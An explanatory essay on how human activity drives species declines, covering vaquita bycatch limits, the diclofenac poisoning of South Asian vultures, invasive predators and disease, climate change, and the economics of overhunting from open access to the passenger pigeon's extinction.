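From August 2022 the Mexican Navy sank more than 400 concrete blocks with three-metre hooks that snag gillnets, Taylor and Rojas-Bracho note in *New Findings Reveal Vaquitas Outside Protected Areas Following May 2024 Survey*. The blocks and naval patrols, which do not depend on anyone's goodwill, have at last almost eliminated gillnets from the sanctuary they cover, according to Cárdenas-Hinojosa, Rojas-Bracho and Taylor (2025) in *Joint visual and acoustic survey finds vaquitas surviving and reproducing*. But the sanctuary is only 12 per cent of the area vaquitas used in 2015, and a fifth of the 2025 sightings were outside it.

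In October 2026 Mexico reduced the zone closed to gillnets from 11,106 square kilometres to 1,562, according to Aristegui Noticias in *La ciencia detrás de la reducción del área de la vaquita marina* (2026). The Center for Biological Diversity, a conservation group, objected in *Mexico Eviscerates Vaquita Protections* (2026) that the new rules open most of the remaining habitat to gillnets. Lorenzo Rojas-Bracho, who chairs CIRVA, defended the change because patrols could not cover the old zone and much of it had no recent vaquita records.

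Concentrating patrols makes sense if they are effective, but the cut left a zone one-third the size of the one CIRVA broadly accepted in 2025, which covered about 4,884 square kilometres. CIRVA also recommended enlarging the core area where all fishing is illegal. Mexico had promised to have satellite tracking of small boats running by May 2024, but it was still not operating in October 2026, according to Méndez (2026), in *Ni para cuándo comience a operar monitoreo de embarcaciones menores*. The new rules postpone it for another year.

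### A legal limit on accidental deaths

The United States sets a numerical limit on how many marine mammals people may kill by accident. The Marine Mammal Protection Act calls it potential biological removal, or PBR, and the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *potential biological removal level* entry gives the three factors that determine it:

PBR = Nmin × ½Rmax × Fr

Nmin is a cautious estimate of the population, normally the 20th percentile of the range of uncertainty. Rmax is the fastest rate at which the population could grow when small, and regulators assume 0.04 for whales, dolphins and porpoises unless they have better data. Fr is a recovery factor between 0.1 and 1, usually 0.1 for endangered species.

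The factor of one half comes from the logistic model of population growth, in which the growth rate falls steadily from Rmax when the population is tiny to zero when the habitat is full. When the habitat is half full, the growth rate is ½Rmax. If people remove that proportion of the population every year, it settles at half of what the habitat can hold. With Fr at 0.1, they remove a tenth of that proportion, and the population settles at 95 per cent of what the habitat can hold.

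For 1,000 animals, an Rmax of 0.04 and a recovery factor of 0.1, the limit (PBR) is 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 2 deaths a year. NOAA Fisheries' *Frequent Questions* explains that all deaths and serious injuries caused by people count towards it, including those from ship collisions. The Code of Federal Regulations puts any fishery that alone takes at least half the limit, here one animal a year, in its most serious category. When deaths exceed PBR, the law calls for a plan to bring them back below it within six months. The stricter long-term goal is to make deaths insignificant, which NOAA Fisheries' *Marine mammals* rule defines as below 10 per cent of PBR, or one death every five years in this example.

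Mexico is not bound by this limit, but if it were applied to seven vaquitas, the low end of the 2025 count, it would allow 7 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.014 deaths a year. That is one death every 71 years, in a species that lives for about 20 years. Annual calving might raise Rmax to 0.06, but the limit would still allow only one death every 48 years.

Even this may allow too many deaths. *Incorporating Allee effects into the potential biological removal level* shows that the standard formula is not cautious enough when low numbers themselves slow a population's growth, for example because animals struggle to find mates.

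Potential biological removal (PBR) limits the total damage regardless of people's intent, much like the impact penalties that some researchers propose for AI agents.

### Gear that catches fewer of the wrong animals

Some gear changes work very well. A turtle excluder device is a grid across the neck of a trawl that lets shrimp through and steers turtles out through a flap. US regulators approve a design only if it releases at least 97 per cent of turtles in tests. In northern Australia, Brewer and colleagues (2006) found that prawn trawls with excluders and other escape openings caught 99 per cent fewer turtles and 6 per cent fewer prawns. The shark catch fell by only 18 per cent.

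Bird-scaring lines trail streamers over the water where baited hooks sink. Melvin and colleagues (2001) tested them on Alaskan longliners and found that a pair cut seabird deaths by 88 to 100 per cent without reducing the fish catch. Crews have some reason to like them, since birds steal bait that could catch fish.

Pingers are small sound alarms that warn porpoises of a gillnet. In a trial off New England, Kraus and colleagues (1997) fitted some strings of nets with working pingers and others with silent ones. The 423 strings with silent pingers caught 25 harbour porpoises, and the 421 with working pingers caught two.

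All three depend on crews using them properly, and someone already netting totoaba illegally has little reason to fit a pinger. Changing gear can also harm other species instead. Sonne and colleagues note that replacing gillnets with longlines in the Indian Ocean tuna fishery might spare some animals while endangering others and increasing the tuna catch.

### Sharks that are worth keeping

Sharks are harder to classify because an accidental catch may be valuable. A shark that is already dead when a tuna crew hauls it in died as a side effect of fishing for tuna, even if the crew sells its fins. If it is alive and the crew kills it for its fins, that is killing for use. Some crews also choose wire leaders, which sharks can't bite through, though they may still call the sharks bycatch.

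Worm and colleagues (2024) estimated that fishing killed at least 80 million sharks in 2019, up from 76 million in 2012. The estimate does not separate intended catches from accidental ones. They also found that laws against finning (cutting off the fins and dumping the body) had not reduced deaths, whereas regional bans on catching or keeping sharks had some success. A crew that can still legally sell the whole shark has little reason to avoid catching it, so some supposedly accidental catch probably belongs under killing for use. Moving it there would lower the share of losses counted as side effects but not the total non-hostile share.

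## Pollution, introduced species and climate change

A fishing crew can see the dolphin in its net, but other activities harm wildlife far away or years later, and the people responsible may never encounter the species affected. When a farmer has a sick cow treated with a drug, a vulture that later feeds on the carcass can die. A species that reaches an island in a ship's cargo can leave the forests there with almost no birds thirty years later.

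### A cattle painkiller and the vultures of South Asia

India's vultures had plenty to eat. The country has more than 500 million livestock, most Hindus do not eat beef, and farmers traditionally left dead cattle in the open for the birds, which can strip a cow to the bone in 40 minutes. India may once have had more than 50 million vultures, but their numbers fell by over 95 per cent in the second half of the 1990s.

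The cause of the bird deaths was unknown for years. According to Chemistry World's *Researchers blame bird deaths on vet drug*, the journal *Pesticide Outlook* was about to publish a paper blaming pesticides in 1999, but the paper never appeared because a virus had come to seem more likely.

*Diclofenac residues as the cause of vulture population decline in Pakistan* (Oaks, Gilbert and colleagues, 2004) describes post-mortems on 259 white-rumped vultures. In 85 per cent of them, uric acid deposits coated the internal organs, which in birds is usually a sign of kidney failure. The researchers tested the fresher bodies for heavy metals, pesticides and viruses, but found nothing that could explain the deaths.

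Since the vultures lived mainly on dead livestock, the team asked 74 vets and drug sellers which veterinary products were toxic to kidneys and could be absorbed through the gut. Only diclofenac, a common human painkiller, met both conditions. The team found it in the kidneys of all 25 vultures tested that had died of kidney failure and in none of 13 others. They also fed 20 captive vultures meat from buffalo and goats treated with diclofenac. Thirteen died, including all ten given the highest doses, while six birds fed untreated meat stayed healthy.

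Diclofenac had been on the market since 1973, but it only became cheap enough to use on cattle in the early 1990s, when a patent expired and Indian companies began making generic versions. Farmers in India started using it on livestock around 1994.

White-rumped and Indian vultures declined by 22 to 50 per cent a year between 2000 and 2003. In *Diclofenac poisoning as a cause of vulture population declines*, Green, Newton and colleagues (2004) simulated the birds' births and deaths and found that lethal doses of diclofenac in only one in 760 to one in 130 carcasses could explain those rates.

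The proportion of lethal carcasses can be so small because a vulture feeds at many carcasses and one lethal one is enough to kill it. If a vulture eats every third day, it has about 120 meals a year. If one carcass in 500 is lethal, its chance of surviving those meals is (1 − 1/500)^120, or 0.79, so 21 per cent of the birds die of poisoning each year. If one carcass in 200 is lethal, 45 per cent die. A pair cannot make up such losses because it raises at most one chick a year. Most treated cattle did no harm, since an animal clears the drug quickly and is dangerous only if it dies soon after a dose.

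India, Nepal and Pakistan banned veterinary diclofenac in 2006 and Bangladesh did in 2010, according to Cook and Green in *NSAID Regulation in Vulture Range States*. (NSAIDs are anti-inflammatory painkillers such as diclofenac and ibuprofen.) But people kept treating cattle with diclofenac from vials meant for humans, and in 2015 India restricted diclofenac injections for humans to single-dose vials.

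Road surveys in northern India suggest that the steep decline in vultures ended by about 2007. Numbers have not generally recovered since, and in 2022 the white-rumped vulture population was about one five-hundredth of its 1992 level. In Nepal, where the safer painkiller meloxicam largely replaced diclofenac, the same species increased by 22 per cent a year between 2013 and 2018, though some of those birds may have come from India.

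A national survey by the Wildlife Institute of India (2025) found vultures nesting at only 120 of 425 historical sites, though it also found new sites. The nests it counted correspond to 1,780 to 1,890 breeding white-rumped vultures and 40 slender-billed vultures. Vultures are doing better in some places, such as Bandhavgarh Tiger Reserve, where the count rose from 172 birds of all species in 2021 to 388 in May 2026 (The Hitavada, *BTR*, 2026). Breeding centres are also releasing captive-bred birds, but these face a growing danger from electrocution (Choudhary, *India's vultures need not just conservation programmes but also protected landscapes*, 2026).

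### What the loss cost people

Without vultures, carcasses rotted in the open or ended up in rivers, and they fed dogs and rats that spread disease. Frank and Sudarshan (2024), in *The Social Costs of Keystone Species Collapse*, estimated how many people died as a result by comparing districts with suitable vulture habitat to districts with little, before and after farmers began using diclofenac. Death rates in the two groups followed similar trends until 1993 and then diverged. By 2000–05, the vulture districts had 0.48 extra deaths a year per 1,000 people, an increase of 4.7 per cent. That comes to about 104,000 deaths a year in a sample of districts with 430 million inhabitants. The figure in headlines such as The Week's *How loss of India's vultures might have led to half a million deaths* is a five-year total.

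The estimate depends heavily on the method. It is 1.26 deaths per 1,000 without an adjustment for each state's own trend in recorded deaths. With that adjustment, it falls to 0.48 in the 153 districts with complete records, and to between 0.16 and 0.26 in a larger set of 324 districts, where it is no longer clearly different from zero. The effect in towns, which often have carcass dumps on their outskirts, persists in both sets. The loss of vultures probably killed many people, but the total could be well below 104,000 a year.

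Farmers had relied on vultures to remove dead cattle and had no reason to want them gone. Most would have been pleased if the birds had suddenly recovered. A side effect can therefore destroy a species that people find useful if nobody knows what is killing it.

### DDT and birds of prey

The insecticide DDT harmed birds earlier and more slowly than diclofenac, which does not build up in the body. DDT lasts for years and collects in fat, so its concentration rises at each step of the food chain, as fish eat many contaminated insects and eagles eat many contaminated fish. In birds of prey, it thinned the eggshells, which then broke under the parent. Related insecticides used to coat seeds, such as dieldrin, killed peregrine falcons outright, as Sumpter and Margiotta-Casaluci (2026) recount in *Ecotoxicology in the Context of Biodiversity Loss*.

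People sprayed DDT out of hostility to crop pests and mosquitoes, but the harm to falcons was a side effect. The United States cancelled most farm uses in 1972, and many of the affected birds partly recovered there and in other countries that banned it. Several African countries still use DDT against malaria mosquitoes and tsetse flies. *Conservation Biology in Sub-Saharan Africa* (Wilson and Primack, 2019) cites research that found no fish-eating birds breeding in some African wetlands.

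### Predators on islands

An introduced animal can multiply without further help from people, whereas a chemical eventually breaks down once they stop using it. Islands suffer most because many had no snakes, rats or cats until people brought them, and their native animals had evolved without defences against such hunters. Some birds had lost the ability to fly, others nested on the ground, and many raised few young. An island species also has no mainland population to replace its losses, which helps explain why introduced species have contributed to so many recorded extinctions.

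The brown tree snake reached Guam, in the western Pacific, soon after the Second World War, probably in military cargo. The island's only other snake was a worm-like species that eats ants and termites. Forest birds vanished first from the south and then, by the mid-1980s, from most of the north. Biologists suspected pesticides and disease. Julie Savidge showed in *Extinction of an Island Forest Avifauna by an Introduced Snake* (1987) that the birds had disappeared from each area at about the time the snakes spread there. Snakes also took the quail she used as trap bait at very high rates in places that had lost their birds.

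Wiles and colleagues (2003) calculated that the snake had severely affected 17 of Guam's 18 native bird species, and that 12 species in all had probably stopped breeding on the main island. In one 100-hectare forest, declines of 90 per cent took an average of 1.6 years. The snakes could also live on lizards, so they kept eating birds even when few were left, just as tuna boats keep killing albatrosses. Rogers and colleagues (2017) estimated that the loss of fruit-eating birds, which disperse seeds, had cut the number of new seedlings of two tree species by 61 to 92 per cent.

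A deliberate release did similar harm on Moorea, in French Polynesia. The giant African snail, which people had spread around the Pacific partly for food, had become a crop pest there. In 1977 officials released the rosy wolfsnail, a predatory snail from the southern United States, to control it. The wolfsnail also ate *Partula*, small tree snails found only on Pacific islands. Clarke, Murray and Johnson (1984), in *The Extinction of Endemic Species by a Program of Biological Control*, mapped the predator's advance and predicted that nearly all of Moorea's *Partula* would be gone by 1987. Their prediction was almost exactly right, though a few survivors of one species later turned up. Zoos kept several other species alive and have been returning them to the islands since 2015.

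The officials were hostile to the giant snail, and the loss of the tree snails was a side effect. But the loss was not wholly unexpected, since Hawaii had released the same predator in 1955 and biologists had already objected that it endangered native snails there.

### A fungus that kills frogs

Diseases can travel in the same way. The chytrid fungus *Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis* infects the skin of amphibians, through which they absorb water and salts. Voyles and colleagues (2009) found that the skin of infected green tree frogs took up less salt. Sodium and potassium in the frogs' blood fell until their hearts stopped.

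O'Hanlon and colleagues (2018) compared the genomes of chytrid fungus samples from around the world and traced the fungus to East Asia. They dated the spread of its deadliest lineage to the twentieth century, when trade in live amphibians was growing. Traders shipped frogs for food, as pets and for laboratories, including African clawed frogs that hospitals used in pregnancy tests. The traders took these frogs for use, but the later infection of wild frogs was a side effect.

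Scheele and colleagues (2019) concluded that the fungal disease chytridiomycosis had contributed to the decline of at least 501 amphibian species, of which 90 were probably extinct. Lambert and colleagues (2020) objected that the published data did not support the link for many of these species. Scheele and colleagues defended their count, arguing that reconstructing past epidemics requires weighing several kinds of evidence. Many of the frogs had disappeared before biologists identified the fungus in 1998, so direct proof will never exist for all of them. Even with a much lower total, the disease would be one of the most destructive known in wildlife.

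### Why climate change counts for less so far

Caro and colleagues (2022) argue in *An inconvenient misconception* that climate change is not yet the main threat to wildlife, contrary to what many people assume, and most of the data support them. Maxwell and colleagues (2016) found that, of 8,688 species that were threatened or close to it, farming affected 62 per cent and climate change 19 per cent. Syntheses that Sumpter and Margiotta-Casaluci cite also put changes in land and sea use, and direct exploitation, well ahead of other causes.

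This is partly because the warming is recent. The world has warmed by about 1.4°C since the late nineteenth century, mostly since the 1970s, whereas people have been clearing forests and draining marshes for thousands of years. Many species can tolerate the warming so far or move to cooler places.

Red List rules also limit how far ahead assessors can project a decline, normally to ten years or three generations, whichever is longer. For emperor penguins, three generations span decades, long enough for the loss of sea ice to count. For a mouse or a small frog, the period may be only ten years, so a species that warming is likely to eliminate by 2080 may not yet qualify as threatened on that basis.

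Climate change is also hard to identify as a cause because it often acts through drought, fire or disease. The golden toad of Costa Rica vanished in 1989 after an unusually dry season. Pounds and colleagues (2006) argued that warming had helped the chytrid fungus kill amphibians in the region. Lips and colleagues (2008) found that declines had moved across Central America in a wave, as they would if the fungus were simply spreading into new places. Climate change can also be overcounted, since assessors sometimes list it as a likely future threat to a species that it has not yet harmed.

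The Bramble Cay melomys, a rodent that lived on a single low island between Australia and New Guinea, is the clearest case so far of an extinction from climate change. Seawater repeatedly flooded the island and killed about 97 per cent of its leafy plants between 2004 and 2014. Nobody has seen the animal since 2009.

More such losses are likely. Luedtke and colleagues (2023) compared successive Red List assessments of amphibians and found that disease and habitat loss accounted for 91 per cent of the moves into a worse category between 1980 and 2004. Since then, climate change has been the main driver of 39 per cent of such moves, slightly more than habitat loss. Freeman and colleagues (2018) resurveyed a Peruvian mountain after about 30 years and found that birds had shifted uphill and several species that once lived near the ridgetop had disappeared. Species in lowland fragments may have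 no route to cooler land, because farms surround the fragments.

*Climate change extinctions* (Urban, 2024) combined 485 studies and estimated that climate change threatens about 1.6 per cent of species with extinction at present temperatures. The figure rises to about 5 per cent at 2.7°C of warming and almost 30 per cent at 5.4°C. These projections depend on uncertain assumptions about how well species can move and adapt, but the steep increase suggests that today's threat counts are a poor guide to climate change's eventual share of wildlife loss.

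### Harm that people knew about

All these cases count as side effects, but the people involved differed widely in how much they knew. No farmer in 1995 could have known that diclofenac killed vultures. Related painkillers had damaged the kidneys of chickens, cranes and quail, as Oaks and colleagues noted, which was a hint of the danger, but no regulator required tests on vultures.

Sumpter and Margiotta-Casaluci doubt that even current methods would reliably catch such a case. About 350,000 chemicals are registered worldwide, and laboratories test them on a handful of species. Researchers recently discovered that 6PPD, an additive that slows the ageing of tyres, reacts with ozone to form a substance that rain washes into streams, where tiny amounts kill coho salmon. The small fish that laboratories commonly use can tolerate at least a hundred times as much.

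Once researchers have identified the cause, anyone who continues is accepting the harm. Governments have responded at very different speeds:

| Product | Cause identified | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Diclofenac for livestock, India | 2004 | Banned in 2006 |
| Ketoprofen for livestock, India | By 2010 | Banned in 2023 |
| Diclofenac for livestock, Spain | 2004, in Pakistan | Authorised in 2013 |
| Tributyltin, a ship paint ingredient that made female sea snails grow male organs | 1981 | France restricted it in 1982; a global ban took effect between 2003 and 2008 |
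| 6PPD in tyres | 2020 | No ban in the United States or the European Union by May 2026 |

Ketoprofen is another livestock painkiller. Journals had described its danger to vultures by 2010, and conservation groups began calling for a ban, according to BirdLife International's *Bans on two more veterinary drugs linked to vulture deaths in India* (2023). India's Ministry of Health and Family Welfare (2023) finally banned it together with aceclofenac, a drug that turns into diclofenac in the body, and noted that safer alternatives were available. India banned a fourth painkiller, nimesulide, at the end of 2024, but Business Standard mentions reports that rural shops were still selling it. Nepal has now banned the same three drugs, though it gave sellers six months to clear their stocks, according to *Vet meds banned* in Nepali Times.

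Spain authorised veterinary diclofenac when the vulture collapse it had caused in Asia was already well known. *Tracing Veterinary Pharmaceuticals through Regurgitated Pellets* dates the first documented death of a cinereous vulture from the drug in Spain to 2020, and reports that its effects there have so far been much less severe than in Asia.

Harm is good evidence of how much people care about a species only when they knowingly accept it. Someone who would have paid to save India's vultures could still have unknowingly poisoned them in 1995. Even people who accept the harm may give the animals some weight. A government that sprays DDT against malaria is trying to save children's lives and may regret the effect on birds. Thirteen years of ketoprofen use is harder to defend, because meloxicam would have done the same job.

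Governments can also act before damage occurs. In 2013 researchers described a second chytrid fungus, which was killing salamanders in the Netherlands. The United States restricted imports of 201 salamander species in 2016, before anyone had found the fungus in North America.

Climate change has continued to cause harm despite early warnings. The 1992 United Nations climate convention set the goal of stabilising greenhouse gases soon enough for ecosystems to adapt naturally, but annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now more than 60 per cent higher than in 1990.

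## Animals and plants killed because people want them

Whalers, trappers and plant collectors target the species they harm, whereas a cattle drug harms vultures as a side effect. They are not hostile to the species they target, since they would lose their trade if it died out.

Some people who live off a species look after it, but others have hunted it almost to extinction. Economists have found several ways this can happen without anyone being stupid or spiteful.

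### Hunting that anyone can join

Open access means nobody owns the animals or limits who may take them. A fisher who spares a fish so that it can breed gives up its whole price, while the benefit goes to whoever later catches the fish or its young. The fisher therefore gains almost nothing by holding back, even if everyone can see the stock is collapsing.

Courchamp, Angulo and colleagues (2006), in *Rarity Value and Species Extinction*, set out the standard model. Left alone, a population of x animals grows by rx(1 − x/K) a year. K is the carrying capacity, the largest number the habitat can support, and r is the growth rate when the animals are few. Hunters kill qEx animals a year, where E is their effort and q measures how easy the animals are to catch. Each animal sells for p, and each unit of effort costs c. Hunters join while there is a profit and leave when there is a loss, so the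 population settles where a day's catch just pays for the day:

x = c/(pq)

Suppose a habitat can hold 100,000 deer, and a hunter kills ten a day when the herd is at full size. A day's hunting costs $100 and a deerskin sells for $50. When the herd has shrunk to 20,000, the hunter kills two deer a day and breaks even, so the herd stays at about that number. If the price of skins doubles, the herd settles at 10,000. If instead a new rifle lets the hunter kill five times as many deer a day from a herd of the same size, the herd settles at 4,000.

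The herd never reaches zero in this model, because the cost of killing a deer rises as deer become scarce. With the original rifle, killing a deer costs $1,000 when 1,000 are left and $1 million when only one is left. Open access by itself should therefore leave a species depleted but alive, unless it leaves so few animals that a disease or a hard winter kills the rest.

Large, slow-growing animals are the most vulnerable to overhunting. In *The Primitive Hunter Culture, Pleistocene Extinction, and the Rise of Agriculture* (1975), the economist Vernon Smith used open access to explain the loss of mammoths and other big herding animals, which took little effort to hunt and each supplied a lot of meat. Nobody owned the herds, so hunters had little reason to avoid the waste found at some kill sites.

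### When killing the whole stock pays best

Giving a single owner all the animals ends competition between hunters, but it may not prevent extinction. In *Profit maximization and the extinction of animal species* (1973), the mathematician Colin Clark showed that even a sole owner can make the most money by exterminating the animals. This happens if the discount rate (the yearly return the owner could earn by investing elsewhere) is far enough above the population's maximum growth rate and the last animals can still be caught at a profit.

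The simplest case is a population with logistic growth, as in the deer example, and no cost of catching the animals. An owner who takes exactly one year's growth, rN(1 − N/K), keeps the stock at N animals. Leaving one more animal alive raises the yearly growth by r(1 − 2N/K). Selling that animal and investing the money earns its price times the discount rate, δ. The owner should keep selling as long as the investment earns more, so the best stock is the one at which the two returns are equal:

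r(1 − 2N/K) = δ, which gives N = (K/2)(1 − δ/r)

If r is 5 per cent and the discount rate is zero, the owner keeps the stock at half the carrying capacity, where it grows by the most animals each year. At a discount rate of 2 per cent, the best stock is 0.5 × (1 − 0.4), or 30 per cent of carrying capacity. At 5 per cent it is zero. At 10 per cent the formula gives a negative number, so the owner should kill every animal immediately.

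Suppose an ocean can hold 100,000 whales, each worth $10,000, and now has 30,000. The stock grows by 1,050 whales a year, and catching only that many brings in $10.5 million a year. Killing all 30,000 would raise $300 million. Invested at 2 per cent, that would earn $6 million a year, so the owner does better to keep the whales. At 10 per cent it would earn $30 million a year, and killing them all would be more profitable.

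Jeremy Cherfas, a science journalist who used to report on International Whaling Commission meetings, could not understand why whalers had nearly destroyed their own business until he read Clark. He explains that "money in the bank grows faster than whales in the sea."

The formula rests on strong assumptions:

- Catching an animal costs nothing. In reality the last whales are hard to find, and they may cost more to catch than they sell for. Sinn (1982) showed that, once an economic model of harvesting includes this rising cost, even a species that grows very slowly need not die out.
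- The price stays constant and does not fall when the owner sells everything at once. An owner who expects the price to rise has a reason to wait. If it rises by 6 per cent a year, a discount rate of 10 per cent has the same effect as one of 4 per cent, and the owner keeps 10 per cent of carrying capacity.
- A small population grows as readily as the logistic curve implies. If a species cannot sustain itself below some minimum number, killing off a small remnant can pay at any discount rate.
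- Living animals earn nothing, and the owner gives their survival no value of its own. Income from whale-watching would raise the best stock.
- The owner has secure control, since an owner who expects poachers to take the animals is back in open access.

Real whaling was closer to open access than to sole ownership, so Clark's result can't fully explain the collapse of the great whales. But it does show that ending the race between fleets might not have saved them. The owner in the model compares the whales with other investments and bears them no ill will, which is indifference in the broad sense.

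### Prices that rise with rarity

The rising cost of hunting a rare species protects it only if the price does not rise even faster. In the deer example, if collectors will pay $2,000 for a skin once only 1,000 deer are left, a kill at that point costs $1,000 and earns a profit of $1,000. There is then a threshold somewhere between 1,000 and 20,000 deer. A herd above the threshold still settles at 20,000, but in a smaller herd each kill makes the remaining deer more valuable and encourages further hunting until none are left.

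Courchamp and colleagues call this the anthropogenic Allee effect. An ordinary Allee effect is a natural handicap of small populations, such as difficulty finding mates, whereas this one is caused entirely by buyers.

Researchers found that villagers in Papua New Guinea charged collectors more for rarer butterflies, even when the researchers adjusted for wing size. Hunting trips for rarer kinds of wild sheep and goats also cost more for trophies of the same size. Soon after scientists described a turtle from the Indonesian island of Roti, its price in the pet trade abroad reached $1,500 to $2,000, and collectors then took almost all of the turtles from the island.

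Protecting a species can draw buyers' attention to its rarity. Over about 30 years, 133 species moved into the strictest category of CITES, the treaty on international wildlife trade. Customs records showed illegal trade in 89 of them, and for 23 of those it peaked within a year of the change. The other 66 had no such peak. Some of the peaks may also reflect trade that became illegal under the new listing, rather than new demand.

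High prices for rare species are also weaker evidence than they seem. Almost anything costs more when it is scarce, but the theory holds only if the price exceeds the cost of finding the last animals. Courchamp and colleagues acknowledged that the only true test would be to follow demand for one species as it became rarer, which they thought infeasible.

The great auk, a flightless seabird of the North Atlantic, may have died out because people wanted it. Commercial hunting for meat, eggs and feathers made it rare, and museums and collectors then competed for the last skins and eggs. *Demographic reconstruction from ancient DNA supports rapid extinction of the great auk* compares the DNA of 41 birds and finds no sign that the species was in danger before intensive hunting began in the early sixteenth century. The paper's population models suggest that hunting alone could have been enough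 to cause the extinction.

### Rare animals on trips that common ones pay for

A species can also die out even if buyers don't pay more for it as it becomes rare. Suppose the deer hunter can still earn $110 a day from a common species of antelope. That income covers the trip, so if he comes across one of the last deer he will shoot it for an extra $50, even though going out just to look for deer would lose him money.

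Branch, Lobo and Purcell's *Opportunistic exploitation* describes a pattern in fishing, hunting and logging. People take the most valuable species first, until it becomes too scarce to be worth pursuing. They then move on to cheaper, more common species, but still take the valuable one whenever they meet it. Income from the common species keeps them working in the area, so the valuable one can be driven to extinction.

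Thurner (2021), in *Key factors that exacerbate declines in exploited multispecies systems*, simulated hunters moving across a grid that held a rare, valuable species and a common, cheap one. When hunters also took the common species, the rare one declined about as much as it did when its price rose with rarity. The effect was greatest when the common species was abundant and brought in a lot of money. *Multiple co-occurring bioeconomic drivers of overexploitation can accelerate rare species extinction risk* (2023) models subsidised hunting together with prices that rise with rarity.

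Steller's sea cow, a huge relative of the manatee that lived around the Commander Islands in the North Pacific, probably died out because people hunted it. *Scientists' warning*, a review of threats to island species, attributes its extinction to Russian fur hunters. They had come for sea otters, whose pelts paid for the voyages, and killed sea cows for meat while they were there.

The economics are much the same as for albatrosses caught on tuna longlines, because people don't stop when the animal becomes scarce, but here the hunter wants the rare animal. Thurner puts accidental and opportunistic killing at opposite ends of a scale, with a species moving toward the opportunistic end as its value rises. Sharks that tuna crews catch by accident and keep for their fins fall somewhere in between.

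### The passenger pigeon

Three hundred years ago, the passenger pigeon was the most abundant land bird in the world. It lived only in eastern North America, but numbered three to five billion, about a quarter of the continent's land birds, according to Blockstein and Tordoff's *Gone forever*. The last reliable wild specimen dates from March 1900 in Ohio, and the last known bird, Martha, died in the Cincinnati Zoo in 1914.

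Passenger pigeons travelled in enormous flocks, following the irregular crops of beechnuts, acorns and chestnuts. In spring they nested in colonies, with one egg in each nest. A colony in Wisconsin in 1871 covered about 2,200 square kilometres and held at least 135 million adults. The birds' main defence was their numbers. Hawks, foxes and wolves fed on the colonies, but there were never enough of them to make much difference.

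Local people had always eaten passenger pigeons. Trappers were selling them in towns before 1800, and by about 1840 the trade had become an industry. Railways then let hunters reach every nesting colony. The United States had 37 kilometres of track in 1830 and more than 48,000 by the Civil War, so dead pigeons packed in barrels could get from a Michigan forest to a distant city before they rotted. About a thousand professional hunters learned by telegraph where the birds had settled.

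In 1860 hunters shipped more than 200,000 pigeons from a nesting near Grand Rapids, Michigan, where perhaps a million birds died. In three months of 1878, hunters at Petoskey, also in Michigan, shipped 1.5 million dead pigeons and 80,000 live ones by rail, and probably as many again by water. Up to ten million may have died at that nesting, when a conservative estimate put the entire breeding population at 50 million.

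Blockstein and Tordoff argue that the passenger pigeon went extinct because too few young survived, not because of the number of adults killed. Netters who caught birds near a colony left the rest nesting undisturbed. But the young were fat and sold even better than adults, so hunters knocked them out of the nests with poles, cut down the trees or set fire to them. People firing guns inside the colonies also frightened parents into abandoning their eggs and chicks. For about 20 years, roughly twice a pigeon's lifetime, the adults raised too few young to replace themselves.

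They therefore deny that overhunting exterminated the species, but by their account hunters also caused the nestings to fail. Almost all the harm came from people who wanted pigeons, although nobody profited from the chicks that starved after their parents fled. Michigan farmers still regarded the birds as pests in the early 1870s, so some of the killing was probably hostile, but the professional hunters came to sell the meat.

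The passenger pigeon became rare too early for its extinction to be largely a side effect of forest clearance, the main rival explanation. In Pennsylvania's main nesting area, clearing began in 1872 but did not reach full speed until 1892, when the pigeon was already very rare. Michigan was still well wooded in 1883, and loggers there took the pines first, which mattered much less to the birds than beech and oak. Blockstein and Tordoff accept that clearing probably contributed to the earlier decline in the East and might eventually have been fatal.

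Rising costs did not stop the hunt while there were still enough pigeons to recover, because a day's catch did not fall in step with the population, as it does in the deer model. The whole pigeon population gathered each spring in probably fewer than a dozen groups, which the telegraph made easy to find, and a hunter could fill his nets as fast at a colony of a million birds as at one of a hundred million. In 1881, professional hunters even emptied a colony in Oklahoma, about 180 kilometres from the nearest railway, using teams of horses and wagons.

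States passed laws against shooting near passenger pigeon colonies in the early 1880s, but they had no effect. The last known attempt at a colony, in Wisconsin in 1887, broke up after about two weeks. The surviving pigeons kept trying to breed, and many of the last specimens were young birds. But they laid white eggs in exposed nests, which predators could easily eat once there were no longer millions of others nearby. The population was already too small to survive by the time the birds became too scarce to be worth hunting.

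### How many species people use

Few species attract an industry like the pigeon's, but people use many. Darimont, Cooke and colleagues (2023), in *Humanity's diverse predatory niche and its ecological consequences*, examined IUCN's records for 46,755 vertebrate species, covering mammals, birds, reptiles, amphibians and most fish. People hunt, catch or collect 14,663 of them, or 31 per cent, and eat 8,037. Of the land species that people use, they keep 74 per cent as pets or for display and eat 39 per cent, and they use some species for both.

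Assessors consider use a threat to 5,775 of the 14,663 species people use, and 1,859 of those, or 13 per cent of all used species, are already threatened with extinction. Perkins's Science News article *Humans exploit about one-third of wild vertebrate species* wrongly gives this figure as 13 per cent of all vertebrates facing extinction. For the remaining 61 per cent of used species, including most of the bony fish, assessors do not list use as a threat. Darimont and colleagues also point out that records of living species omit those that hunters have already wiped out.

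In *Trading species to extinction*, Hinsley, Willis and colleagues (2023) searched the scientific literature and the Red List and counted 319 species and subspecies that had reportedly gone extinct, or survived only in captivity or cultivation, at least partly because of trade. But 200 of these were cichlids, small fish in the African Great Lakes, whose disappearance biologists have linked to the Nile perch, a predator introduced for the fishing industry. Nobody was selling the cichlids, so their loss was a side effect, and excluding them leaves 119.

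Plants account for 22 of the 319. Collectors of garden plants took the last wild specimens of several African cycads (slow-growing, palm-like plants) and helped eliminate Sprenger's tulip from the wild. Loggers felled the Chile sandalwood for its scented timber. The causes of many losses remain uncertain, and only 18 extinctions appeared both in the literature and among the Red List cases. Some authors attribute the loss of the huia, a New Zealand bird, to collectors, whereas the Red List gives habitat loss as the cause, possibly with hunting.

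In *Disentangling the global drivers of species use and use-driven extinction risk*, Morton, Baruch-Mordo and colleagues tried to establish which uses harm birds and mammals. They started with 1,558 threatened or near-threatened species for which assessors had listed hunting, collecting or a similar activity as a threat. A program searched more than 39,000 sentences of Red List text for any that mentioned both a particular use, such as food or the pet trade, and damage to the species. Its results closely matched the researchers' own reading of the text for 200 species, and they checked its firmest classifications by hand.

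One study found an explicit link between human use and threats to 518 species, or 3.1 per cent of all living birds and mammals. The pet trade threatened 140 bird species, and hunting for food threatened 69. Among mammals, hunting for food threatened 241 species, the pet trade 88 and use in medicine 55.

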